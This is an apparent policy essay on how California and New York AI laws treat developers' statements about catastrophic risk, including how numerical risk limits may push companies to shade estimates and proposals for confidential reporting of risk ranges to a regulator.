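New laws in California and New York forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published an honest 0.5% estimate of the probability of harm, with its reasons, should be fairly safe even if an attack followed, because one attack doesn't show that the estimate was unreasonable. It would be in legal trouble if its evaluators had privately said 5%. The laws are therefore a good deterrent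 to lying about a number, but they do little to deter vagueness, because it is hard to prove that calling a risk "low" was false.

Both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. An attorney general could enforce a promise not to release any model with more than a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, but could hardly enforce a promise to consider whether the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for their most important actions, and noted that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so lawsuits and bad publicity probably matter more.

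A numerical limit can also give a company a reason to distort its own estimate. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and an evaluator honestly puts the probabilities of three steps at 20%, 20% and 1%, which multiply to 0.04%. If her managers persuade her to lower each by two-fifths, to 12%, 12% and 0.6%, the result is about 0.009% and the model passes. SaferAI's two groups of experts disagreed by more than two-fifths about a single step of a cyberattack, so it would be hard to show that any one change was dishonest. A company can also evade a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly or redefining the threshold, but outsiders can repeat a test more easily than a judgement.

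A company can avoid these problems by refusing to state a number, but the public still bears whatever risk the company's leaders have decided to accept. The laws also don't reward evaluators for accuracy. They punish false statements and broken promises, so an evaluator can be wrong every time without breaking a rule, as long as the errors are honest and reasonable.

A legislature could change some of this by requiring every large developer to give a regulator a numerical range for the probability of harm. No company would then stand out for having made the calculation. The regulator could keep the figures confidential, compare them between companies and score any estimates that later events can test. Under the Code, the AI Office already gets most of what it would need to do this, except the range itself.

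Confidentiality alone would not keep the figures out of court. California exempts developers' summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, which is different from protecting them in a lawsuit. A broader legal protection for honest estimates would encourage evaluators to speak plainly, but it would also deprive victims of evidence when a company knew the danger was high and released the model anyway. A narrower rule could stop lawyers from using the mere existence of an estimate against a company, while letting them use the figure if it was above the limit the company had promised to respect.
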